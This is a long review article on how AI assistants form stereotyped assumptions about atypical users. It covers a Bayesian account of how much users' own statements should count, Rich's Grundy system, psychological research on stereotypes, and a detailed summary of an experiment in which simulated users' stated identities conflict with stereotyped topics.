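# Stereotyped assumptions by AI assistants about atypical users

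## What it means for an assistant to stereotype its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini usually have very little information about the people they answer, but a good answer to a question about dinner, dating apps or a mortgage depends on who is asking. Assistants fill the gap with assumptions, many of them based on what is common among users in general or in a group the user seems to belong to. An assistant stereotypes its user when it applies such an assumption even though the user has given it evidence against it. Atypical users are most at risk, because their goals, tastes or circumstances differ from the ones most common among users in general or in a group they belong to.

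*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) gives a simple example. A simulated user introduces himself as a man to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that anyone can download. He then asks for advice about his interests, including clothing design, which is stereotypically associated with women. The model ends up treating him as a woman.

### Three conditions for a clear case

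The exchange is a clear case of stereotyping because it meets three conditions: assumption, contrary signal and action. The assistant assumed something about the user based on a group, though the assumption could equally have been based on the typical user. The assistant had access to something the user had said or done that counted against the assumption, but acted on the assumption anyway.

A stereotype overrides the person only when the assistant can read a signal that contradicts it. Without such a signal, the assistant is guessing in ignorance. For example, a man may have mentioned his gender last month to an assistant that keeps no notes between chats. If he gives no sign of it today, a wrong guess about his gender is made in ignorance. Signals also differ in strength. The statement "I am a man" settles the question of gender, while an interest in powerlifting only makes it more likely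 that the user is a man.

Showing that a model acts on an assumption also requires separate evidence. Researchers can often detect an assumed trait in a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained for this purpose, even when the model's answers show no sign of it. The probe establishes that the model has made the assumption, but researchers can tell whether it ever affects the user only from the answers.

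Many studies show only that a model makes an assumption about its user. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that most earlier work looked at a model's response to one request, which leaves little room for a user to contradict anything. Longer conversations do not fix this by themselves. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write matched five-turn dialogues that differ only in whether each user turn carries a cue to race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby. This design isolates the effect of the cues very well, but because no dialogue states the user's group, it cannot distinguish a reasonable first guess from a stereotype that would persist after the user had stated their identity. Each study below is therefore marked with the conditions it meets. The experiment behind the clothing-design example meets all three.

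### Two routes to the error

An assistant can get its user wrong by relying on a typical-user default, which is what it assumes about someone it knows nothing particular about. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men in America and asked them to paste a fixed set of questions into their own chatbot accounts in the spring of 2025. When asked to recommend five cuisines, ChatGPT included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of the 387 people who got an answer. Four people got Ethiopian and one got Vietnamese. This is evidence of a default, but many of the 378 presumably like Italian food, and the count does not show who had told ChatGPT about other tastes.

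An assistant can also keep a default assumption after the user plainly states something that contradicts it. Neplenbroek and colleagues read a sample of conversations in which users began by stating their gender, in some cases non-binary. When asked what to wear to a black-tie wedding, all three models they tested divided their advice into sections for men and women, and rarely mentioned non-binary people. Non-binary users thus got advice that left them out, even though the models had not mistaken them for members of another group.

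The other route is demographic inference, in which the assistant guesses the user's age, gender, race, class or similar trait from cues such as a name, a dialect or a hobby. The assistant may put the user in the wrong group, as when it assumes that a man interested in clothing design is a woman. Or it may identify the group correctly but infer something false about the individual, as when it recognizes that a user is a retired woman and wrongly supposes that she wants her instructions kept simple.

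The routes call for different remedies. If the default fails a user, the assistant usually needs to know more about them, but if an inference fails them, every further detail may be another cue to misread. It can be hard to tell which route produced an answer. ChatGPT suggested Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants in Wang and colleagues' study, only two of whom identified as queer men. The underlying model suggested no such specialized app when the researchers queried it directly, outside any user's account. This points to some inference from the accounts, but its basis remained unclear.

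Stereotyping the user is distinct from bias about third parties and from ordinary factual error. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes a standard test for the first, in which a model evaluates two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. Bias there would harm the applicant, while the user might be a bank clerk about whom the model assumes nothing. Factual errors can concern the user without involving a stereotype. When simulated children gave their age and asked for their year of birth, two of the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested miscalculated and gave years that would make the children teenagers. One of the two mentioned that its training data ended in 2023, so it probably subtracted from the wrong year rather than relying on a belief about children.

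### Where the assistant's picture of the user comes from

A language model's information about its user is mostly text. The model itself does not ordinarily change to record facts about each person who uses it. With each new message, the software around the model can combine the developer's instructions, any information it holds about the user, the conversation so far and the message itself, and the model produces its answer from all of this. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organization, describes these parts.

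The current conversation is the assistant's most direct source of information about its user. The software sends earlier messages back to the model, in full or as a summary, up to a length limit. The model no longer receives details beyond that limit, and a new chat starts without any of the earlier conversation unless the software has saved it elsewhere.

A stated profile lasts beyond a single conversation. Users can fill in account settings such as age, location and language, and many products let them write instructions about themselves that apply to every conversation.

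Memory consists of notes about the user that the assistant's software saves and supplies to the model in later conversations. Users ask for some of these notes. The system creates others without instruction, by summarizing past chats or picking out details such as names, places and preferences. A product may also use a separate model to summarize the user's behaviour as a string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen warn that it is hard to determine what such a profile captures, and harder to let users see or control it.

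It can be hard to tell how the system chooses what to save, even for people trying to steer it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new ChatGPT accounts and tried to get political opinions saved to memory. They repeated a set of one-line statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored nothing. When they argued for abortion rights in a longer discussion, it saved a note after eight messages, a third-person paragraph about what the user "strongly supports". After that, it immediately saved a single sentence in favour of diversity programmes. On another account, it saved nothing after eleven messages in support of gun rights.

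The notes then affected ChatGPT's answers on topics the two researchers had not planted opinions about. They asked eight such questions in new chats. The answers to the account with Republican-leaning opinions mentioned "economy" and "local" more, while those to the Democratic-leaning account mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. The researchers used one account for each persona and read the answers largely qualitatively, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. It shows assumption and action but no contrary signal, since every planted opinion fitted the party stereotype.

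Stereotyped assumptions also come from associations learned in training. A model trained on human writing learns which foods, hobbies, jobs and turns of phrase go with which kinds of people, and it brings those associations to every conversation. This puts atypical users at a disadvantage because correcting the assistant doesn't change the model. The correction is stored in the conversation, the profile or the memory, and it can be lost from any of them, so the model may make the same assumption again in a later chat.

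### From Grundy to language models

Designers of computer systems once used stereotypes openly. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) argued that people judge each other using traits that tend to go together, and that a program could do the same to avoid asking dozens of questions.

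Each stereotype in Grundy was a list of traits, each with a value and a confidence rating of up to 1,000. Grundy immediately applied one called ANY-PERSON to each new user, which predicted middling values for nearly every trait. Its ratings were very low so that anything more specific would replace its predictions. In one user model that Rich printed, nationality is listed as USA, with a rating of 100 and ANY-PERSON as the only reason, so the model recorded that this was a default for a typical user. Grundy also made demographic inferences. When a user typed the name John, it activated its MAN stereotype and predicted a tolerance for violence, a liking for suspense and fast plots, and no interest in romance.

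Grundy could also correct its wrong assumptions about a user. John described himself as Jewish, among other things, and Grundy inferred that he was interested in religious questions. It recommended a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun, and he declined. Grundy then went through its reasons for the choice, starting with the least certain, and asked whether the problem was the depth of the characters, the romance or the politics. His answer to the fourth question showed that he did not care about the relationship of man to God, and Grundy changed that entry in its model of him. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) states that a user's direct answers can outrank the system's inferences, which can outrank the predictions of stereotypes.

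Grundy worked fairly well in a trial with 23 people, who liked the look of 72% of the books it chose with the help of its user models and 47% of the books it picked at random. Random choice is easy to beat, however, and the trial did not compare the stereotypes with a good default for everyone. Rich also reported that ten users fitted stereotypes that predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them had it. The tenth was definitely not interested, even though he matched three such stereotypes, which gave the program more reason to be confident about him than about most of the others. Rich noticed another weakness that is relevant to any system of this kind. Early inferences carry more weight than later ones because they determine which questions the program asks next.

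Later dialogue systems extracted facts from what the user said and saved them in an external store. Current language models work more like Grundy, except that nobody wrote their stereotypes. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, the models infer users' characteristics from cues and hold them in their internal representations "entirely unprompted". Rich could open the MAN stereotype in a file, read what it predicted and lower a rating, but a language model has no such entry. It also has no built-in rule that gives priority to what users say about themselves.

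### Explicit and implicit personalization

Explicit personalization adapts answers to what the user has stated, whether in the conversation, in a profile or in reply to a question. Implicit personalization adapts them to traits the assistant has inferred. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024), the source of the latter term, gives the example of the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests that the user is American, so the answer is brown. Someone who writes "colour" probably means a soccer ball, which is black and white.

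They also give a formal test. Let B be the user's background as the model infers it, and Y the model's response. Implicit personalization takes place if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)).

The "do" means setting the inferred background, B, to a given value while keeping the meaning of the question the same. If the spread of likely responses changes, B affected them. Nobody could reliably locate B inside a model and set it by hand, so Jin and colleagues approximated this by rewriting each question in the style of another group, keeping its meaning, and comparing the answers to the two versions. The test covers whether the model assumes a background and acts on it, but not whether the assumption is right or whether the user has contradicted it, so helpful guesses can meet the test as well as harmful ones.

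Stereotyping can follow from explicit information too. When a user states her age, anything the assistant supposes about her eyesight or savings is its own inference. Studies of personalization often leave out such inferences. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people's use of personalized models over time, gave the models information about each participant and told them not to speculate beyond it. The study therefore could not observe what it calls "second-order personalising", in which a model adjusts to its own inferences about the user, and it names this as an important gap.

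Assistants should not ignore groups altogether. Rich opened with the example of a librarian who is asked for books about China. A small child, a prospective tourist and a scholar of Eastern thought need different books, and the same recommendations would suit at most one of them. Wang and colleagues point out that people may want an assistant to consider their culture when it suggests food, but object if it suggests different jobs because of it. Jin and colleagues also judge adaptation case by case. They consider adapting to American or British usage good for the user, and giving worse answers to people from poorer backgrounds plainly bad. Telling believers in misinformation what they want to hear pleases the user but harms society.

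Views differ on what an assistant should assume about users who have said nothing about themselves. Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that implicit personalization can help people, but argue that it should not rest on stereotypical associations alone and that a model should ideally stay neutral about such users. By that standard, even answering that a football is brown looks doubtful, since the answer rests on one letter and a generalization about who spells that way. An assistant could avoid the guess by describing both balls, though its answer would be longer. Under either view, it would be wrong to answer "brown" to someone who has just mentioned growing up in Leeds.

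## How much a user's own evidence should count, in theory

A user who mentions growing up in Leeds almost certainly means soccer when they say "football". Most remarks are weaker evidence, and an assistant has to weigh them against what it knows about users in general. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct weighting. It starts from a prior, the probability of something before considering any evidence about this individual, and determines how far each piece of evidence should move that probability.

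### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of a group want A and 10% want B. These could be a recipe with meat and one without. Of the people who want B, 80% make a certain remark. Of those who want A, 10% make it too. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of B divided by the probability of A:

odds of B after the remark = odds of B before it × P(remark | wants B) / P(remark | wants A)

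The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the remark is eight times as likely from someone who wants B as from someone who wants A. The odds that the user wants B start at 1 to 9, and one remark raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. An ideal reasoner still narrowly favors serving A. A second, independent remark multiplies the odds by eight again, to 64 to 9, or 88%, and the ideal reasoner switches to B.

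"Independent" means that among people who want the same thing, those who make one remark are no more likely than the rest to make the other. If the second remark only rephrases the first, the probability of B stays at 47%. A user who could have made the remark but didn't is more likely to want A, so after one remark and one missed chance, the probability of B is only 16%.

### Who bears the errors

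Suppose 1,000 such users each have two chances to make the remark. The ideal reasoner gives B only to people who make it both times. Of the 100 B-users, 64 do so, and the other 36 wrongly get A. Of the 900 A-users, nine make the remark twice and wrongly get B. The reasoner fails 36% of B-users and 1% of A-users, but no other way of using the same remarks would fail fewer people in total.

A reasoner that gives evidence half its weight does much worse. In odds form, half weight means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, so two remarks together multiply the odds by 8 instead of 64. The probability of B reaches only 47%, so the reasoner serves A to everyone.

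| How the reasoner decides | B-users failed, of 100 | A-users failed, of 900 | Total failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bayes' rule | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Bayes' rule, evidence at half weight | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bayes' rule, but starting from even odds | 4 | 171 | 175 |

When a B-user makes both remarks, the half-weight reasoner raises its estimate from 10% to 47%, but it still gives that user the same answer as an assistant that ignores everything people say.

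Economists call the kind of unequal treatment the ideal reasoner produces statistical discrimination. It means treating people differently because their group helps to predict something one cannot observe, rather than out of dislike for the group. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain unequal pay and hiring. In a simple version, an employer estimates an applicant's ability by taking a weighted average of their test score and their group's mean, with more weight on the score the more reliable the test is. If the group averages 50 and the applicant scores 80 on a test that deserves 60% of the weight, the best estimate is 68. That is too low for an applicant whose true ability is 80, even though the employer's estimates are right on average. A less reliable test would pull the estimate down further. Similarly, an assistant that understood one dialect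 less well than another would have reason to rely more on group averages when answering speakers of that dialect.

If an assistant ignores the group and starts from even odds, it judges nearly all the B-users in the table correctly but misjudges 171 A-users. When users have only one chance to make the remark, an assistant using Bayes' rule misjudges all 100 B-users and no A-users, while one starting from even odds misjudges 20 B-users and 90 A-users. Starting from even odds therefore adds ten errors per thousand people, but the errors no longer all fall on the minority. Probability theory cannot determine whether that is preferable, nor can it resolve the moral objection that some people have to any statistical inference about a person.

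### Limited evidence and underweighted evidence

Some errors about atypical users follow from limited evidence, but underweighting that evidence is a separate fault. In the example, limited evidence accounts for 36 of the half-weight reasoner's 100 failures and underweighting for the other 64. If users have a third chance to make the remark, Bayes' rule favours B for anyone who makes it at least twice, and gives the wrong answer for about 10 of the 100 B-users. The half-weight reasoner requires all three remarks and is wrong about 49.

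A fair test therefore compares an assistant with an ideal reasoner who has the same evidence, not with someone who knows the user. A study that finds more errors for atypical users has found a real harm to them, but it has not yet shown that the assistant gives the wrong weight to what they say.

Economists who study human judgement use a formula with a separate weight for each ingredient. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) gives it in this form, after a 1980 model by David Grether:

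odds after = (likelihood ratio)^α × (odds before)^β

Bayes' rule sets both α and β to 1. The half-weight reasoner has an α of ½. A β above 1 exaggerates the prior, which can cause the same error. With α at 1 and β at 2, two remarks leave the probability of B at 44%, so every B-user again gets A. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell whether an assistant discounts what users say or exaggerates what is typical.

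Discounting is sometimes right. If the second remark only repeats the first, the half-weight reasoner's 47% is correct. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system built on a language model, includes an exponent below 1 for this kind of correction, because multiplying many pieces of evidence at full strength can produce overconfidence. The cues in a conversation often overlap too. For example, an interest in powerlifting and a question about protein powder are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

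This excuse is weaker when a user states something plainly. If a statement is 1,000 times likelier to come from a B-user, then even at half weight it raises the probability that the user is a B-user to 78%. A reasoner would have to give the statement less than about a third of its proper weight to keep treating the user as an A-user. Mild caution about evidence is therefore an unlikely explanation when an assistant keeps treating a user as a woman after he has said he is a man.

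### Unequal costs and the option to ask

So far every failure has counted the same. If some are worse, the best action can change while the probabilities stay where they are. The ideal reasoner should serve B whenever

odds of B > cost of failing an A-user / cost of failing a B-user.

After one remark, the odds that the user is a B-user are 8 to 9, so B is the better choice if failing a B-user is more than 1.125 times as bad as failing an A-user. If B means a recipe without nuts and the remark hints at an allergy, failing a B-user is easily that much worse. Without the remark, it would have to be more than nine times as bad.

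*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) applies the same separation of belief from decision to an assistant's memory. It defines the ideal memory as the one that minimizes the expected loss to the user, given what the history supports. A user's liking for gardening is equally credible whether they ask for a train ticket or for weekend ideas, but it matters only to the second request. The working system attaches to each note its supporting evidence and the situations where it applies, so the assistant can tell a repeated statement from a guess based on one purchase. It does not calculate the probabilities this definition requires.

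Asking the user is a third option. After one remark, the best guess is wrong 47% of the time, so a question is worthwhile if answering it would bother the user less than 47% as much as a failure would. After two remarks, this limit falls to 12%. The half-weight reasoner gives B a probability of only 24% after one remark, so it will sometimes guess when it should ask. After two remarks, it gives B 47% and is very willing to ask, and a truthful answer would keep it from failing the B-user.

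People seem to want assistants to behave roughly this way. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had annotators in five languages choose among replies to 500 dialogues. When a user's preference was well established, annotators chose a reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When later remarks made the preference uncertain, they chose such a reply only 8.5% of the time and mostly preferred one that asked, checked or offered options. In the uncertain cases, 59% of replies from the eight models studied still acted mainly on the old preference. Users had stated these preferences themselves, so the result concerns stale information rather than group stereotypes, but the assistant faces the same choice between acting and asking.

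### Where the prior comes from

An assistant rarely has survey figures like the 90% and 10% above. Researchers who build systems to infer people's goals from their behaviour lack such figures too, and some use a language model to estimate them.

The underlying method is Bayesian inverse planning. The system considers a set of possible goals, works out how a person with each goal would probably act, and raises the probability of the goals that fit what the person did. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) calculates

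P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

In its model of action, people usually, but not always, take the easier route to a goal. Its prior gives more probability to nearby goals. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which uses similar reasoning to design animations, all possible goals start out equally likely.

Treating every goal equally becomes impractical when there are very many. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) studies people guessing which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks, where 9 to 11 blocks can make between 150 and 800 English words. It suggests that people first think of words that familiar letter sequences bring to mind, then check those against what they see. In richer settings, language models can propose the candidates. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a model writes possible explanations of a person's behaviour as short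 programs, and Bayes' rule then reweights them. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system called GOOD, which keeps probabilities for goals phrased in ordinary language and updates them from dialogue. A language model can also supply the likelihoods. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot uses one to predict what the human would do under each goal, then compares the predictions with what the human did.

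A language model's prior reflects what was common in its training data. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes such a prior as the distribution over responses that the model learned for a given domain. An unusual goal therefore starts with a low probability, and a user who has one must supply more evidence. A goal shared by one person in ten becomes the best guess after two independent remarks as strong as the one in the example, while a goal shared by one in a thousand takes four. At half weight, the rarer goal takes seven. Frequencies in the training data may also be wrong for the assistant's users, because how often people write about a goal is a poor guide to how many have it.

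A system may also fail to consider the user's real goal. Suppose it draws 20 possible goals at random from a distribution that gives the real goal a 1% chance each time. The real goal will be missing from the list 82% of the time. No evidence can then raise its probability unless the system draws new candidates as the conversation continues.

### How language models weigh evidence

Empirical results conflict on whether language models underweight evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this using a model's own probabilities. In one example, they recorded the model's odds that a speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker professed a taste for "social observers". They also recorded the probability the model assigned to that remark if the speaker was a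 fan of each author. These two probabilities determine how much the odds should shift under Bayes' rule.

All the models Imran and colleagues tested shifted too little. The ten models with listed figures made, on average, between 0.30 and 0.48 of the required shift, compared with 0.5 for the half-weight reasoner. At those weights, the B-user in the worked example would need three or four remarks instead of two. The larger models mostly came closer to the full shift, but none of the models tested had more than about 15 billion parameters, and none had gone through the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Imran and colleagues could not say why the shifts were small. Noise in their estimates of the required shift would also lower these ratios, so part of the shortfall may come from the measurement.

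In other experiments, models made the opposite error and gave new evidence too much weight. In a test reported in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model began with a strong belief in a hypothesis and dropped to 51% after reading new evidence, while properly combining the two gave 74%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models' beliefs moved most at the first piece of data, which apparently overwrote most of the prior. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires at first, but less well as a game went on. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that a model asked directly for its current belief, for instance about someone's preference, often gave one inconsistent with answers it had already received.

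*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an assistant's work, a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and was then shown which one the user chose. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stayed fixed. Gemma 2 9B, the model that assumed a man interested in clothing design was a woman, agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, roughly what chance would predict. Training it on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised agreement to 84%, while training it on the users' actual choices raised it only to 69%.

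Even the ideal assistant did not always pick the flight the user wanted, because its evidence was limited. The model trained on true choices also made recommendations that used less information about the user's preferences than its internal activity contained. An assistant can therefore fail a user whose preferences it has partly inferred.

These experiments show that models can err in either direction, depending on the task and the kind of evidence. None of them tested cases where what a user had said conflicted with a social stereotype, so they don't establish how an assistant treats such a user.

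### What people do with stereotypes

Psychologists who study the same problem in people use the term *individuating information* for what one knows about a person beyond their group. In *A continuum of impression formation, from category-based to individuating processes*, Fiske and Neuberg (1990) proposed that people first judge someone by category, then turn to the individual's own traits and behaviour if they have a strong reason to understand the person or if no category fits.

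Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard offered a rival theory in 1996. *Making Sense of People* (Thagard and Kunda, 1997) describes it as a network in which stereotypes, traits and behaviours influence one another at once. Ideas that fit together strengthen each other, and ideas that conflict weaken each other, until the network settles on an impression. A stereotype's influence depends only on its links to everything else in the network, so it has no initial advantage.

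The evidence suggests that relevant individual information affects people's judgements more than group membership does. Thagard and Kunda cite a 1980 finding by Anne Locksley and colleagues that a person's behaviour can undermine a stereotype's effect on how others rate that person's traits. Kunda and Thagard's 1996 paper pooled the available experiments. As Rubinstein and Jussim (2025) report in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, highly relevant individual information had an average effect of r = 0.71 on people's stated judgements, where 1 is the maximum. Group membership had an average effect of 0.25, even when people knew nothing else about the person.

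Experiments with invented groups show the same reversal. In *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, participants learned that Niffians are competent and Laapians are warm. With no other information, they judged a Niffian called Ibbonif more competent than a Laapian called Reemolap. When descriptions of the two contradicted the stereotypes, they judged Reemolap more competent.

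However, even a large effect can be smaller than Bayes' rule requires. The pooled figures compare two influences only with each other, and the 0.71 comes from information that was highly relevant to the judgement. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* compared the judgements of 5,138 participants with the rule itself. The correct answers in its tasks required setting group differences aside, but participants let those differences affect their judgements of individuals, whether the groups differed by gender, race, nationality or age.

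Stereotypes also persist more on indirect measures, which infer associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures instead of asking for their opinions. Rubinstein and Jussim found that information about an individual that contradicted a stereotype reversed the bias on these measures in some studies but only reduced it in others.

Research on base rates has often concluded that people use group frequencies too little, whereas research on stereotypes concludes that people use beliefs about groups too much. *Base rates, stereotypes, and judgmental accuracy* (1996) points out this contrast. It argues that beliefs about groups improve judgements when they are accurate and worsen them when they are not, so researchers have to check whether each belief is accurate.

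A stereotype can also change what the evidence seems to mean. Thagard and Kunda describe a finding that people interpreted the same push as violent when a Black person did it and as jovial when a White person did. In Bayesian terms, the stereotype changed the apparent likelihood ratio, so a reasoner that also includes the stereotype in its prior counts it twice.

Evidence that overrides one part of a stereotype may leave the rest in place. In another experiment that Thagard and Kunda describe, people read about a construction worker or an accountant who had not reacted to an insult. They rated the two men as equally unaggressive, but still thought the construction worker was more likely to punch or curse someone. Thagard and Kunda explain that his calm response removed the idea that he was aggressive but did not affect beliefs about his social class, which people also associate with punching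 and cursing. A user who corrects one of an assistant's assumptions may likewise find that it still makes others that usually go with it.

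## Controlled conversations in which the user contradicts the stereotype

Neplenbroek and colleagues designed the experiment behind the clothing-design example to test whether a language model gives more weight to a user's stated identity than to stereotyped topics in the conversation. They generated 14,000 short conversations, including 7,500 in which a simulated user stated one identity and then raised topics stereotypically associated with another. This makes the experiment the most direct test of the problem so far.

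### The conversations

The experiment covered 13 groups: four age groups, from children to older adults; women, men and non-binary people; Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people; and people of high and low socio-economic status. The researchers collected 404 stereotyped items for these groups, such as miso soup for Asian people, beer for men and going to the mall for teenagers. Most came from 141 social science articles. Some are only beliefs about a group, while others are things its members do like more than average. The researchers found no suitable items for non-binary people, so the experiment includes non-binary users but no non-binary stereotypes.

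Each conversation opens with a greeting, which may state the user's identity ("Hi, I'm a teenager"). In each of the next six rounds, the user names a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asks for advice. For example, a user might say that miso soup is a favourite food and ask what else to try. The researchers used templates for the users' messages, so they controlled exactly what each user revealed.

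The conversations came in several versions. In one, users state an identity and then discuss neutral things, such as bread or watching movies, which tests whether a model retains the statement. In another, users state no identity and discuss stereotyped things, which tests what the model infers from topics alone. In the conflict version, the stated identity and the topics point to different groups. There were 30 such pairings, with 250 conversations each. The models tested were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

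### Four ways to measure the assumption

The researchers measured each model's assumption after the greeting and again after one, three and six rounds. They removed each test question afterwards, so it did not affect the rest of the conversation.

To build a probe, the researchers gave the model hundreds of greetings, each followed by the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is", or the same with age, race or socio-economic status. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of that sentence, as a long list of numbers for each layer. The probe learned a set of weights for each group and for "no information". It uses each set to compute a weighted sum of the numbers, then picks the option with the highest total. On the greetings, the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers. The researchers then applied them later in the conversations and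 averaged the results over the last five layers.

Surprisal uses the same unfinished sentence but measures which word the model expects next:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | conversation + unfinished sentence)

A more likely word has lower surprisal, and the group whose word has the lowest surprisal counts as the model's assumption. This measure only compares the groups with each other. If "female" has a probability of 4% and "male" 2%, it records "female", even though the model will probably write neither.

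The other two measures use answers that a user could see. One uses direct questions, such as "What is my gender?" The other uses indirect requests for which the user's identity should matter, such as requests for a story about the user's favourite hobby, an email signature with pronouns or advice on what to wear to a black-tie wedding. A program searched the answers for words that name a group and counted only those answers that named exactly one group.

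### Results when the topics are neutral

The models mostly retained what users had told them. After six neutral rounds, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in 69% to 100% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of identity. Llama's probes identified the stated group more than 90% of the time for every kind of identity, and Gemma's did so at least 87% of the time. OLMo's probes were less accurate, identifying the stated group only 44% of the time for gender.

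The models were less consistent in reporting what they had retained. By the end of the conversations, Llama correctly answered between 60% and 97% of direct questions. Gemma correctly answered 41% of those about race, 15% of those about gender and none of those about socio-economic status, mainly because it declined to answer or named no group.

### Results when the topics contradict the statement

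Users who stated their race were stereotyped less often, but how much less depended on the model. When users discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics without stating their race, Llama's probe classed them as Hispanic 54% of the time. This fell to 1% for users who had said they were Asian or Black, and to 37% for those who had said they were White. Gemma's probe classed users as Hispanic 89% of the time when they had not stated their race, and between 59% and 74% of the time when they had.

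The table shows some of the 30 pairings at the end of the conversation, in percent.

| Model | User's statement | Topics stereotyped for | Probe: stated group | Probe: stereotyped group | Surprisal: stereotyped group | Indirect answers naming the stereotyped group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Non-binary | Women | 37 | 60 | 98 | 26 |
| Gemma | Man | Women | 56 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| Gemma | Woman | Men | 69 | 29 | 18 | 8 |
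| Gemma | Black | Hispanic people | 24 | 74 | 59 | 2 |
| Gemma | Black | White people | 97 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | Woman | Men | 55 | 39 | 30 | 6 |
| Llama | Man | Women | 61 | 29 | 69 | 3 |
| Llama | Asian | Hispanic people | 99 | 1 | 84 | 1 |
| Llama | White | Asian people | 43 | 54 | 0 | 7 |

In ten of the 30 pairings, Gemma's probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. One of the ten was nearly a tie. In the other nine, which include every pairing with non-binary or White users, the probe picked the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated one 24% to 39%. Llama's probe was mostly accurate about race, but its error rate for gender reached 38.6% for women who discussed stereotypically male topics.

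Stereotypically White topics had almost no effect on Gemma's probe, even though White users were easily misclassified when they discussed other groups' topics. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* reports a similar asymmetry in film recommendations. Cues that the user was Black shifted the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues that the user was White shifted none. This may be because the models already treat stereotypically White interests as ordinary, so these interests reveal little about anybody. If so, a Black user who likes them would be less likely to be misclassified than a White user with stereotypically Hispanic tastes.

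OLMo more often lost the user's stated identity than replaced it. When men discussed stereotypically female topics, its probe detected "male" in 42% of cases instead of 81%, but never "female".

Some high error rates have little to do with stereotypes. Based on surprisal, Gemma classed non-binary users as female 98% of the time when they discussed female topics, but also 92% of the time when they discussed neutral ones. The word "non-binary" is probably so much rarer than "female" that it seldom has the lower surprisal. Similarly, OLMo's probe classed 91% of teenagers with childish interests as children, but also 65% of teenagers with neutral ones.

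When asked directly, the models almost never named the stereotyped group, and Gemma did so in none of the 30 pairings. But they could also fail to name the user's own group. Gemma correctly named the race of 72% of Black users after neutral topics, but only 18% after stereotypically Hispanic topics and 34% after stereotypically White ones. After the White topics, its probe still found "Black" 97% of the time, so a mistaken internal assumption cannot explain all of the omissions. Part of the cause may be that only the stereotyped conversations include character traits, because the researchers could not find neutral ones. Lines such as "My friends always joke about me being lazy" might make a model more reluctant to discuss race.

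Indirect questions produced the clearest errors that users could see. For Gemma, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose in all four gender pairings. When non-binary users discussed female topics, 26% of answers named only women, up from 14% after neutral topics, and the share naming only non-binary people fell from 57% to 31%. When men discussed female topics, the share naming only women rose from less than 1% to 9%. These cases meet all three conditions for stereotyping the user. Neither of the other models shifted as consistently. Llama's main change was again an omission. It named the race of White users in 67% of indirect answers after Hispanic topics, down from 90%, and called them Hispanic in 11%.

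### What an internal reading can prove

For Black users who discussed Hispanic topics, Gemma's probe indicated the wrong race 74% of the time, but only 2% of the model's indirect answers named that race. The 74% overstates the evidence that Gemma misidentified these users' race without revealing it in its answers. Such an error, if it exists, might affect the model's responses to requests that the researchers did not try.

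The count of answers probably misses some effects. Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed that Llama sometimes replied in Spanish to users who said they were Hispanic and offered "budget-friendly" options to those with low incomes. The program detected neither, because the answers did not name the group. It also scored only the answers to test questions, which were cut off at 100 tokens (well under 100 words). It did not score the advice the models gave during the six rounds, so an assistant could give stereotyped recommendations throughout those rounds and still pass.

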